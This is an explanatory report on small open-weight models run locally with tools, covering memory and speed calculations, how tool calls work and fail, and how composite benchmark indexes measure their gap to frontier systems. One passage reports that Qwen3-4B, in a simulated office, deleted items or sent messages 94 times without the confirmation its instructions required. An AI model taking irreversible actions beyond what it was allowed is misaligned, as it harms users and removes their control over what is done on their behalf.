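# Small open-weight language models run locally with tools: what they can and cannot reliably do

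## What a small local model is and how it uses tools

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. It handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. It computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Other software picks one of those tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, determine the probabilities. Training on a very large body of text sets these parameters, and they don't change afterwards.

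The strongest models, called frontier systems, usually run in data centres, and people reach them over the internet. Some developers publish a model's parameters, and anyone whose computer has enough memory can run such an open-weight model at home, offline and with no charge per question. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) calls a model open source only if its developers also release the training data and code. Licences also differ. Google's Gemma 4 models and most of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba are released under Apache 2.0, which lets people use, change and sell them. The terms for the first three generations of Gemma allowed Google to restrict use remotely.

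"Small" here means fewer than 30 billion parameters in total, which is little by current standards. In the same week of August 2026, Alibaba published one model with 27 billion parameters and another with 2.4 trillion, and the larger one takes up 4.9 terabytes at full precision, according to *Qwen3.8*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that prepares compressed models for home use. The smaller one fits on a single graphics card.

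On its own, a language model produces only text, and its training data stops at some date, which Google DeepMind gives as January 2025 for Gemma 4. People therefore connect local models to tools, such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or the lights and thermostats in a house. Tools let a small model do a good deal more, but they also add places where errors can occur.

### The models and their sizes

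The two families that matter most here are Gemma and Qwen. Google released Gemma 4 in four sizes on 2 April 2026 (9to5Google, 2026) and added a fifth on 3 June, which *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents as a model for laptops. Qwen3.8-27B followed on 14 August, according to Qwen's release log. Qwen's smaller models, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, date from March and belong to the older Qwen3.5 generation. At the start of December, Google released CellGemma, a version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs (Razzaq, 2026).

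| Model | Released (2026) | Total parameters | Used per token | Context window (tokens) | Memory for a 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | April | 5.1 billion | 2.3 billion "effective" | 128K | 2.9 GB |
| Gemma 4 E4B | April | 8 billion | 4.5 billion "effective" | 128K | 4.5 GB |
| Gemma 4 12B | June | 12 billion | all | 256K | 6.7 GB |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | April | 25.2 billion | 3.8 billion | 256K | 14.4 GB |
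| Qwen3.8-27B | August | 27 billion | all | 256K | 16–19 GB |
| *Comparison:* Gemma 4 31B | April | 30.7 billion | all | 256K | 17.5 GB |
| *Comparison:* Qwen4-35B-A3B | December | 35 billion, plus a 20.5-billion lookup table | about 3 billion | 1M | 20.5–24.7 GB, table on disk |

The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. In the last column, Google calculates its figures from the parameter count and adds 20% for overhead, while Unsloth gives ranges that cover different 4-bit builds. Neither company's figures include the memory a long conversation uses.

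The two smallest Gemma models run on phones and on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card. The 12B Gemma model needs a laptop with at least 16 GB of memory, according to *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026). *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a 24 GB graphics card as workable for Qwen3.8-27B and a 32 GB one as comfortable.

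The figures in the "Used per token" column depend on how each model is built. Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 4 31B are dense models, which use every parameter to produce every token. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain 128 parallel blocks called experts, and a small routing component selects 8 of them for each token, alongside one that always runs. "A4B" refers to the model's active parameters, the 3.8 billion of 25.2 billion used for each token. The "E" in E2B stands for "effective", because Google's headline figure leaves out tables that hold more than half of the model's 5.1 billion parameters. Each layer looks up only a few numbers in these tables for the current token.

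Two even newer models run on home hardware. In November, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model that runs on a laptop (Constantin, 2026, *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*). Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December. It has an Apache 2.0 licence and works with the usual local programs, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The Qwen model is too large to count as small but is a useful comparison, partly because of its unusual design.

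### How much memory a model needs

Developers normally publish parameters at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. For a 27-billion-parameter model that comes to

27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 GB,

which is more than any consumer graphics card holds. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. At exactly 4 bits, the same model would need 13.5 GB.

Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they also store scale factors. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so each group of parameters shares a scale factor that converts those values back into approximations of the originals. In the common Q4_0 format, one 16-bit factor for every 32 parameters brings the average to 4.5 bits per parameter. Many builds also keep the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. A typical 4-bit file of Qwen3.8-27B is about 17 GB, or 5 bits per parameter. Rounding loses some accuracy, so Google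 trained special versions with simulated rounding to limit the loss. *Gemma 4 QAT models* also introduces a format for phones that shrinks E2B to 1 GB.

The parameters are only part of the bill. During generation, the software stores intermediate results for every earlier token, because recomputing them each time would be very slow. This store is the cache, and it grows with the text. The dimensions that Qwen publishes for Qwen3.8-27B are enough to work out its size. Only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention, the operation that compares the current token with all earlier ones. For each token, each of those 16 layers stores two sets of 4 × 256 numbers:

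16 layers × 2 × 4 × 256 × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes, or 64 KB per token.

When the context window is full, at 262,144 tokens, the cache takes about 17 GB, as much as the 4-bit model itself. The other 48 layers keep a running summary of fixed size. If they worked like the 16, the full cache would take 69 GB. Gemma 4 also saves memory by limiting many of its layers to the most recent 512 or 1,024 tokens.

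A 24 GB card that holds a 17 GB model has about 7 GB left, enough for roughly 100,000 tokens of context before other overheads. Tool descriptions, tool results and the model's intermediate reasoning all share that context, and a few long web pages can fill much of it. The context window listed in a model's specification is an upper limit, and home hardware often runs out of memory before reaching it.

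### What limits the speed

To produce one token, the processor has to read every active parameter from memory. For a single user the arithmetic itself takes less time than the reading, so there is a simple ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

Nvidia's RTX PRO 5000, a professional graphics card in Popular AI's comparison, reads 1,344 GB per second from its memory. That limits it to 79 tokens per second with the 17 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B and 25 with the 16-bit version. Quantization therefore makes the model faster as well as smaller. With the 17 GB version, an older RTX 3090, which reads 936 GB per second, could reach 55 tokens per second. A laptop whose memory delivers 100 GB per second could reach 6, roughly an adult's reading speed.

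A model with few active parameters can generate text faster because the computer reads fewer parameters for each token. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 3.8 billion active parameters, which take up 2.4 GB at 5 bits each, so the same laptop could generate at most about 42 tokens per second. Google DeepMind describes the model as almost as fast as one with 4 billion parameters. However, it needs nearly as much memory as a dense model of the same total size, because the next token may need different experts and all 25.2 billion parameters therefore have to be in memory.

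The ceiling is only a rough guide. A long cache adds to the bytes read for each token, while drafting can produce more than one token per reading of the parameters. In drafting, a small auxiliary component proposes several tokens and the full model checks them in one pass. Both Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8-27B come with such a component. A model's storage size also doesn't always predict its speed. According to *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026), Inkling 2 Mini stores 24 layers but does the work of 48, because it runs its middle twelve layers three times for each token.

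Speed matters more for tool use than for chat, because modern models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer and may do so before every tool call. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much reasoning they write. Qwen3.8-27B uses its highest level by default, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning at 55 tokens per second take a minute and a half. Qwen warns that lowering the effort can cause more failures and retries in multi-step tasks, which can make the whole task take longer.

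### Qwen4's lookup table

Qwen4-35B-A3B goes further in separating stored parameters from active ones. Besides its 35 billion ordinary parameters, it has 20.5 billion in a table whose entries it looks up by address. Qwen's download page lists 57 billion in total, which is consistent with adding the table and a drafting component of about 2 billion to the ordinary parameters.

Kellogg explains the mechanism. Suppose the model is processing the last word of "the Eiffel Tower", and each word is one token. The software takes the last two tokens and the last three, and uses a fixed formula to convert each group into eight row numbers. That gives sixteen rows, each holding 128 numbers set during training. Together they form a list of 2,048 numbers, which the model's second layer adds to its own intermediate results in proportions also learned in training.

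At 16 bits the whole table takes 41 GB, but one token needs only

16 rows × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 4,096 bytes.

Even at a hundred tokens per second, this comes to less than half a megabyte per second, which an ordinary solid-state drive can easily deliver. The row numbers also depend only on the text so far, so the software can start fetching while the first layer is still running. It can't fetch the experts of a mixture-of-experts model this early, because the routing depends on results the model hasn't computed yet.

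InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* tested this on two home machines. The 4-bit version's table took 11.5 GB and stayed in ordinary memory or on a drive. The rest of the model took 22.3 GiB on an RTX 3090, where it generated about 127 tokens per second, more than twice the ceiling for a dense 27-billion-parameter model on that card. On a 12 GB RTX 3060, which cannot hold all the remaining parameters, it generated 34 tokens per second. Forcing the table onto the graphics card made generation 60 times slower.

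The table's contribution is less clear. Kellogg cites an experiment by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, on an earlier model with a similar table called Engram. The researchers switched the table off after training and repeated the tests. Scores fell by 56 to 71% on factual recall but by only 7 to 19% on reading comprehension. This suggests that the table holds many facts and that reading comprehension depends mostly on the rest of the model. However, mathematics scores also fell substantially, and a model trained without the table would probably have stored some of those facts elsewhere. Other developers have taken the same approach. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) introduced a model with 68.5 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active and over 30 billion are in tables. If the approach spreads, parameter counts will become an even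 worse guide to the hardware a model needs.

### One tool call from start to finish

A model uses a tool by writing a request in an agreed format. The software around it, called the harness, then runs the program, which the model cannot do itself. Machine Learning Mastery's *How to Implement Tool Calling with Gemma 4 and Python* builds a small harness around Gemma 4 E2B. One of its tools reports the weather, and the first test question is about the weather in Ottawa.

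The harness sends the model the question and a description of each tool, which gives the tool's name, a sentence on what it does, and the arguments it takes. The weather tool requires a city and accepts a unit, Celsius or Fahrenheit. The model chooses a tool using only this information, so a vague description, or two tools with similar ones, can lead to the wrong choice.

**The call.** If all goes well, the model produces structured output equivalent to this:

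```json
{"name": "get_current_weather",
 "arguments": {"city": "Ottawa", "unit": "celsius"}}
```

The model can get these two lines wrong in several ways. It may skip the call and make up a temperature, name a tool that does not exist, leave out the city or drop a bracket. Constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format, prevents the dropped bracket but not a well-formed request for the wrong city. The harness also has to recognise the call. Model families write calls in different notations, and Qwen's instructions for starting a server name the parser that fits its models. With the wrong parser, a correct call can end up as ordinary text, so the tool does not run.

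**The execution.** The harness finds the function with that name and runs it. This function gets the city's coordinates from one service and the weather from another, and either service may be down. It can also return the wrong result without an error. It accepts the first place that matches the name, so someone in Ottawa, Illinois, may get the weather in Canada. It treats every unit other than "fahrenheit" as Celsius, so a call with "F" returns a Celsius reading. A user would probably blame the model for both mistakes.

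**The returned result.** The harness adds the function's output to the conversation and runs the model again. In the tutorial's code, if the arguments do not fit the function, the script prints an error on the screen, adds nothing to the conversation, and still asks the model for a final answer. The model then has the question and its own call but no data, so it may make up a result. A better harness would return the error message to the model so that it could correct the call.

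In the final step, the model turns the tool's result into a sentence for the user. It can still miscopy a number or add a forecast that the tool never supplied. False or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact are called hallucinations. A correct tool result makes them less likely but does not rule them out. The tutorial's script stops after this second output, so it does not run any further tool call the output contains. Tasks in which one call depends on the result of another need a harness that repeats the cycle until the model stops making calls.

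### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The tutorial reports hundreds of prompts over a weekend with no reasoning failures by the model, including on a question that needed all four available tools. This is good evidence that a very small model can choose among four clearly different tools, but it is not much evidence of how the model would handle forty tools or long tasks.

The same request can also turn out differently on different days. Both Qwen and Google DeepMind recommend settings under which the software draws each token at random, in line with the model's probabilities. A model that produces the right call today may produce a wrong one tomorrow from identical text. So it makes a large difference what a test counts as success. If a model completes a task with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then over *k* attempts

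- the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
- the chance of success every time is *p*^*k*.

If *p* is 70%, a model has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, and a 34% chance of succeeding all three times. Published results use both measures, as well as plain averages. For one of its benchmarks, Qwen reports "Pass@3", the share of tasks that a model passed at least once in three trials. This measure suits a programmer who can run three attempts and keep the one that works, but not someone whose model controls the heating. In this report, "reliably" means that the model succeeds every time.

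Assuming that failures are independent is a simplification, because they often cluster on particular tasks. A model with a 70% average may pass the same seven tasks out of ten on every attempt and always fail the other three. This is much better for the user than independent failures, because the user can learn which tasks to avoid. Only repeated trials of the same task can distinguish the two patterns.

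Success rates also multiply within a task. If each call succeeds 95% of the time and nothing catches the errors, a task of ten calls succeeds about 60% of the time. The tutorial recorded no failures, but if "hundreds" means 300 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (the usual 95% bound). At that rate, a task of twenty calls would fail almost one time in five.

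## Composite indexes and the distance to frontier systems

A composite index combines scores from several tests into one number, usually a weighted average. Developers and journalists often quote the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, run by the company of the same name. In August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on this index, 11 points below the leading model. By December it scored 20, roughly 38 points below the leading model. The model had not changed, but Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the tests. Any estimate of how far small models are behind frontier systems therefore depends a good deal on which version of the index one trusts.

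### How nine tests become one number

Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October, has nine tests in four categories. Each category counts for a quarter of the total.

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Best score at launch | Private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects with thousands of source files | 15% | 1,812 (Elo) | Yes |
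| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | 78% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | 33% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 15% | 46% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | 67% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks on the command line | 15% | 63% | No |
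| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | 72% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions without any tools | 15% | 48 (from −100 to 100) | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Very hard exam questions from many fields | 10% | 68% | No |

Most of these results are percentages, so the index can average them directly. AA-Briefcase instead produces an Elo rating, mostly from comparisons between pairs of submissions. According to Artificial Analysis's published methodology, the index converts this rating by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000, and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. The best rating, 1,812, becomes 0.656 and contributes 9.8 of the 15 available points. AA-Omniscience enters as two parts, 10% for correct answers and 5% for a low hallucination rate, so a model that declined every question would get 5 points.

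A composite score can hide very uneven abilities. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, reports that Mistral Large 4 scores 26 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. The overall score therefore has different implications for someone who wants help with office documents than for someone who wants help with physics.

Artificial Analysis tests models through the companies that host them, so its scores don't measure how a particular 4-bit file performs on a particular laptop. It also averages over all attempts, so you can't tell from a score which tasks, if any, a model completes every time.

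The score also depends on reasoning effort. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 at the highest setting, but Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* lists 44 at medium effort, 43 at low effort and 35 with reasoning switched off. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that the model generated 160 million tokens across all the tests at the highest setting, compared with a median of 43 million for comparable models. An RTX 3090 running the 17 GB version at its maximum of 55 tokens per second would need 34 days to generate that many. A home user who lowers the effort to get faster answers will get performance closer to the low-effort score of 43.

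### From 52 to 20

| Index version | Highest score | Small model | Gap | Comparison model above 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (April 2026) | 57, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 | 42, Qwen3.5 27B | 15 | 39, Gemma 4 31B |
| 4.1.1 (August) | 63, Claude Opus 5 | 52, Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 30, Qwen3.5 35B A3B |
| 5.0 to 5.0.2 (October to December) | 58, Claude Opus 5.5 | 20, Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 25, Qwen4-35B-A3B |

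The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), which also gives Gemma 4 26B A4B a score of 31. Towards AI's *Open Models Find Their Role as Agent Token Bills Rise* reports 29.2 for Gemma 4 12B in June. So the laptop-sized 12B model scored only slightly below the larger Gemma, and both scored far below the best 27-billion-parameter model.

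Qwen3.8-27B's August score of 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index attracted attention because it equaled that of GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, at its maximum effort (Willison, 2026), and was just one point below those of two far larger open-weight models, GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion). Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 of the index with 63, as Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that month. Qwen3.8-27B ranked first among the 135 open-weight models with between 4 and 40 billion parameters, whose median score was 9.

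智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release of Qwen4-35B-A3B, gives the December figures. The model scored 25 at its highest effort, while Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling 2 Mini and Nanbeige4.3-33B each scored 20. Artificial Analysis now uses version 5.0.2 of the index, which still has nine tests, some of them updated.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score in October, at 58, but newer models have come out since. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on the index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's separate Progress Index on 3 December. So the gap is probably somewhat wider than 38 points now.

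A change of index version alone can move an older model's score considerably. Qwen3.5 35B A3B scored 37 on version 4.0 and 30 on version 4.1.1, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B* later listed it at 19. The top score also fell, from 73 to about 50, when version 4.0 replaced an easier set of tests in January, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. In the autumn of 2026, unusually, the leader's score barely moved while the best small model's score fell by more than half.

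### Why the gap widened

The simplest explanation is that the new tasks are harder. When the best models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores can't rise much further, so weaker models can catch up. Qwen's published results for Qwen3.8-27B include several examples. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, it scored 89.2 against 91.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship of February 2026. On the programming test LiveCodeBench it was slightly ahead, with 90.3 against 88.8. On Humanity's Last Exam, where top scores were further from the maximum, it was 9 points behind.

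Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench from its index in January. It removed GPQA Diamond in September because the leading models had saturated the test, as it explained when it launched version 4.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Of the nine tests behind the score of 52, five are now gone and four remain in newer versions. Artificial Analysis tends to remove tests at about the time small models get good at them.

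Removing easy questions from a test can widen the gap between two models even when neither model has changed. The physics test CritPt has 70 questions, and version 5 leaves out the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every one of five attempts. If a strong model solved all 30 of those and 72% of the remaining 40, while a weak one solved 90% of the 30 and 10% of the 40, they would score 84% and 44% on the full test, a gap of 40 points. On the remaining 40 questions alone, the gap would be 62 points.

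Strict grading also turns a modest difference in accuracy on each step into a large difference in the final score. A model passes a GDP.pdf task only if it meets every criterion, and the 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or nearly 13 per task. If a model met each criterion 95% of the time, independently, it would pass about 52% of tasks. At 85%, it would pass about 13%. FrontierCode gives no credit to a change that fails any blocking check, and Terminal-Bench-Science requires all of a task's tests to pass.

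**Tuning to public tests.** The other explanation is that small models' scores on the old tests were higher than their ability warranted. If a test's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Developers can also train a model on problems that closely resemble a well-known test, without using the questions themselves. Either way, the score rises more than the model's ability on other work. Private questions remove most of this advantage. Their share of the index rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in version 4.2 and 60% in version 5, and Artificial Analysis said this was partly to prevent "gaming".

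There is some evidence that tuning played a part. Version 5's coding category has one public test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, and one private test, FrontierCode. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large Chinese model whose developer had promised to release its weights, led all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On FrontierCode, no open-weight model scored above 28%, while the leading model scored 46%. Tuning could explain this pattern, but so could the difference in tasks. Fixing a real project so that its maintainer would accept the result may be harder for these models than completing a task at the command line.

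Other results point towards difficulty as the main reason for the wider gap. If private questions were the main reason, the gap should be largest on the private tests, but among the best models it is largest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and 34% on them, against leading scores of 68% and 63%. This isn't decisive either, because Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index. Developers had had little reason to train for it, and a new test can work much like a private one.

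Closed models offer a better comparison. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 52 in August, the same as Qwen3.8-27B, and its successor, GPT-6 Luna, scored 28 in December. If the successor is at least as capable, the older Luna would have lost at least 24 points in the move to version 5. Qwen3.8-27B lost 32, so at most 8 points of its fall are specific to that model. This estimate is crude, since the two Luna scores may come from different effort settings and OpenAI may also tune to public tests. But the large fall was evidently not confined to open-weight models.

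The timing fits too. Doubleword, a company that hosts open-weight models, lists Qwen's 35B-A3B class at 18.2 on version 4.3, from September. So the scores of small and fairly small models had already dropped sharply before version 5, while the best open-weight model of any size was still only 3 points behind the leader. The September changes added long office projects and long documents, which seem to have hurt models with few parameters much more than open-weight models in general.

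Harder tasks probably account for most of the wider gap, and tuning for a smaller part. Nobody can calculate the exact split from the published totals, because Artificial Analysis changed the tasks, grading, weights and share of private questions at the same time. Separating the two effects would require testing the same models on public and private questions of equal difficulty.

The fall from 52 to 20 shows that the 11-point gap in August depended on the tests used then and poorly predicted performance on long, strictly graded work. It doesn't mean that Qwen3.8-27B is a third as good as Claude Opus 5.5, or that its earlier results were fake. Many household jobs are much easier than anything in version 5, so two models 38 points apart on this index might both turn on the right lamp every time.

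### The delay in months

Another measure of the distance is the time since a closed model first reached the same score. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that models that fit on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch added that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

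In Epoch's data, how far a small open-weight model lags behind frontier models depends heavily on the test. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model, on 5 August 2025. It scored 49 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, a level that OpenAI's o1 had passed eight months earlier. It scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, which o1-mini had reached almost eleven months earlier. On LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, GPT-4o had passed its rating nearly fifteen months earlier. The lag was longest on LMArena, which is the hardest of the three to prepare for with practice questions. This is consistent with Epoch's warning, though a single model is weak evidence.

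More recent estimates show shorter lags, but for different models. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, as measured by its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Raschka used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177.

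All of these figures track the best open-weight model of any size. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would need 550 GB of memory at 4 bits each, more than twenty 24 GB graphics cards hold. A person can legally download such a model but can't run it on a laptop. Mozilla's report lists the best index score for each level of hardware. The best model for one server was 10 points below the top, and the best for a single graphics processor was 23 points below. Qwen3.8-27B was much closer to the top on version 4.1.1, so Mozilla's single-processor figure may rest on an older model.

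Epoch's entries for some models near the 30-billion-parameter line allow a rough estimate of how far they trail the frontier. A hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B A3B, released in February 2026, scores 144.9. OpenAI's o3 reached 147.3 in April 2025, which puts the Qwen model about ten months behind. Epoch's interval for the Qwen model runs from 141.0 to 151.4, which includes the scores of both o3-mini, from January 2025, and GPT-5.1, from November 2025, so the data are consistent with a lag of anywhere from three to thirteen months.

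The April comparison from Artificial Analysis shows a similar delay. Qwen3.5 27B matched the score of GPT-5 at medium effort, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Qwen3.8-27B appears to have shortened the delay in August, but the available scores give only a minimum for its length. GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, scored 55 on version 4.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the frontier had passed 52 nearly four months before Qwen3.8-27B came out, and perhaps well before that.

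A lag of eight to ten months is a fair summary for early 2026 and is within Epoch's original range. There is no equally good figure for December, because converting Qwen3.8-27B's score of 20 into a lag would require version 5 scores for the closed models of 2025. Since small models lost so much ground on the new tests, their lag on long, difficult tasks is probably longer than the older comparisons suggest.

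### Closest and furthest behind

A small model that matches an older frontier system overall is usually better at some things and much worse at others. In the April comparison, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on a group of tests that involve tools and planning, while GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46. Gemma 4 31B, slightly too large to count as small, beat GPT-5 at low effort by 36% to 27% on a command-line test and by 23% to 18% on Humanity's Last Exam.

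The open-weight models trailed GPT-5 on factual knowledge, however. AA-Omniscience's own scale subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives zero for declining to answer. GPT-5 scored −10 at both effort levels, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45. Even the largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30. Artificial Analysis attributes the weakness largely to size, and notes that more reasoning effort doesn't close the gap. This makes sense, since a model can't work out a fact such as someone's date of birth by reasoning.

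Small models come closest to current frontier systems on short, well-defined problems that a program can check, such as the programming tasks in LiveCodeBench. They also follow precise instructions well. On IFBench, which tests this, Qwen3.8-27B scored 79.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.5. These results warrant some caution because the figures are the developer's own and both tests are public.

The gap to frontier systems is widest on long research and software tasks. Most open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested scored below 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. A model that scores 10% falls 8 index points behind GPT-6 Astra on that test alone. On FrontierCode, Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 16.1, according to its developer. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an older Qwen model with over 100 billion parameters, scores 27.1, so the new design has not removed the advantage of size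 in this kind of work.

The current closed models closest in score to the small ones are therefore companies' cheaper alternatives to their flagships. GPT-6 Luna is 3 points above Qwen4-35B-A3B and 8 above Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's equivalent, scored 36 in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 even at its lowest effort setting, 15 points above Qwen3.8-27B.

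## Tests of single tool calls

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index consists largely of long tasks, and small models do badly on it. Many requests at home need only one tool call, and the gap between small and frontier models is much narrower on these. In a test of single calls, the model receives a request and some tool descriptions, and a program compares its output with the expected call. On the best-known test of this kind, a model with 4 billion parameters scores about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier system from the autumn of 2025. Models of every size have more trouble when they should not call a tool.

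### How a test scores a call

Suppose that on Tuesday 1 December 2026 someone tells an assistant, "Remind me to call the plumber on Thursday." The harness offers tools for creating reminders, sending email and searching the web. The reminder tool requires a title and a date, and it also accepts a priority. The model produces this call:

```json
{"name": "create_reminder",
 "arguments": {"title": "Call the plumber",
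               "date": "2026-12-04",
               "priority": "high"}}
```

A thorough test checks six things:

1. Is the syntax readable? Yes. The brackets and quotation marks are all in place, so a program can parse the call.
2. Is it the right tool? Yes.
3. Are all the required arguments there? Yes, both of them.
4. Are the values right? No. 4 December is a Friday.
5. Is the call free of invented arguments? No. The user never mentioned a priority.
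6. Did the request need a call? Yes. If the user had said "I'm calling the plumber on Thursday, no need to remind me", any call would have been wrong.

Even with constrained decoding, the reminder program would accept this call without an error message. The assistant would report success, and the user would get the reminder a day late.

Argument values are the hardest part to score. "Call plumber" is as good a title as "Call the plumber", so a test needs either a list of acceptable answers or a tolerant comparison, and even then it will sometimes mark a good call as wrong. Tests also differ in how they score partial success. In *PluginEval* (2026), a request that needs several tools fails unless the model makes every call with every argument correct.

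A call can also pass all six checks even though the user didn't want it made yet. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, point out that public tests mostly score whether a call is well formed. In their simulated office, Qwen3-4B had instructions to ask before doing anything irreversible, but it deleted items or sent messages 94 times without confirmation.

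### Five models under 2 billion parameters

In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) applied the first five of these checks to very small models, running on an ordinary processor and without extra training. They wrote 100 prompts for five simulated tools: weather, web search, a calculator, email and a to-do list. Each prompt named the tool, gave every argument and value, and asked only for the call, so the models had to copy the details into the right format but didn't have to work out what the user wanted.

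Each model answered every prompt twice. In the greedy run the software always took the most probable token, and in the sampling run it drew tokens at random. Before scoring, a clean-up program removed any text before the first curly bracket or after the last. The table shows how many of the 100 responses passed each check and all the checks before it.

| Model and run | Readable | Right tool | All arguments | Right values | No extra arguments |
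|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, sampling | 83 | 82 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, greedy | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, greedy | 82 | 75 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, sampling | 54 | 42 | 35 | 32 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B, sampling | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, sampling | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Phi-1.5, sampling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pythia, TinyLlama and Phi produced no readable calls at all in their greedy runs.

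Most failures were formatting errors. Of the 658 unsuccessful responses, 588 were unreadable and only 3 failed because of a wrong value. The scorer stopped at the first error, however, so the unreadable calls may have had other errors. Without the clean-up program, only 5 of the 1,000 responses would have been valid, so a harness that expects a bare call, with no introductory text, would have rejected nearly all of them.

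A score in the high seventies overstates how much a user could rely on Qwen2.5-1.5B, because only 60 of the 100 prompts succeeded in both the greedy run and the run with sampling. In the greedy run, the model got every calculator, to-do and email request right but failed all 20 weather requests because of formatting. A user could work around that by avoiding the weather tool. With sampling, the model handled 70% of the weather requests, but its calculator score fell from 100% to 70%.

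Shahriar and Mastoi measured memory use and response time separately, with three prompts per model and responses of at most 50 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B used 7,960 MiB of memory and took 31 seconds per response on average, while the 0.5B model used 3,637 MiB and took 11 seconds. These figures are much higher than they need to be because the models ran at 32 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B would fit in less than 1 GB. The memory readings are also rough, since Pythia's was 2,201 MiB, less than half of what its parameters alone occupy at 32 bits.

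These scores are a poor guide to current small models. All five models tested are old, and four are base models, which have learned only to continue text, not to follow instructions. The researchers also didn't use the chat format that developers train their assistants on. Gemma 4 E2B, which had no reasoning failures over a weekend in Machine Learning Mastery's tutorial, is a much better guide to what a phone-sized model can now do. The experiment does show that a model can fail at tool use because of formatting alone, even when the prompt contains the whole answer.

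### The Berkeley leaderboard

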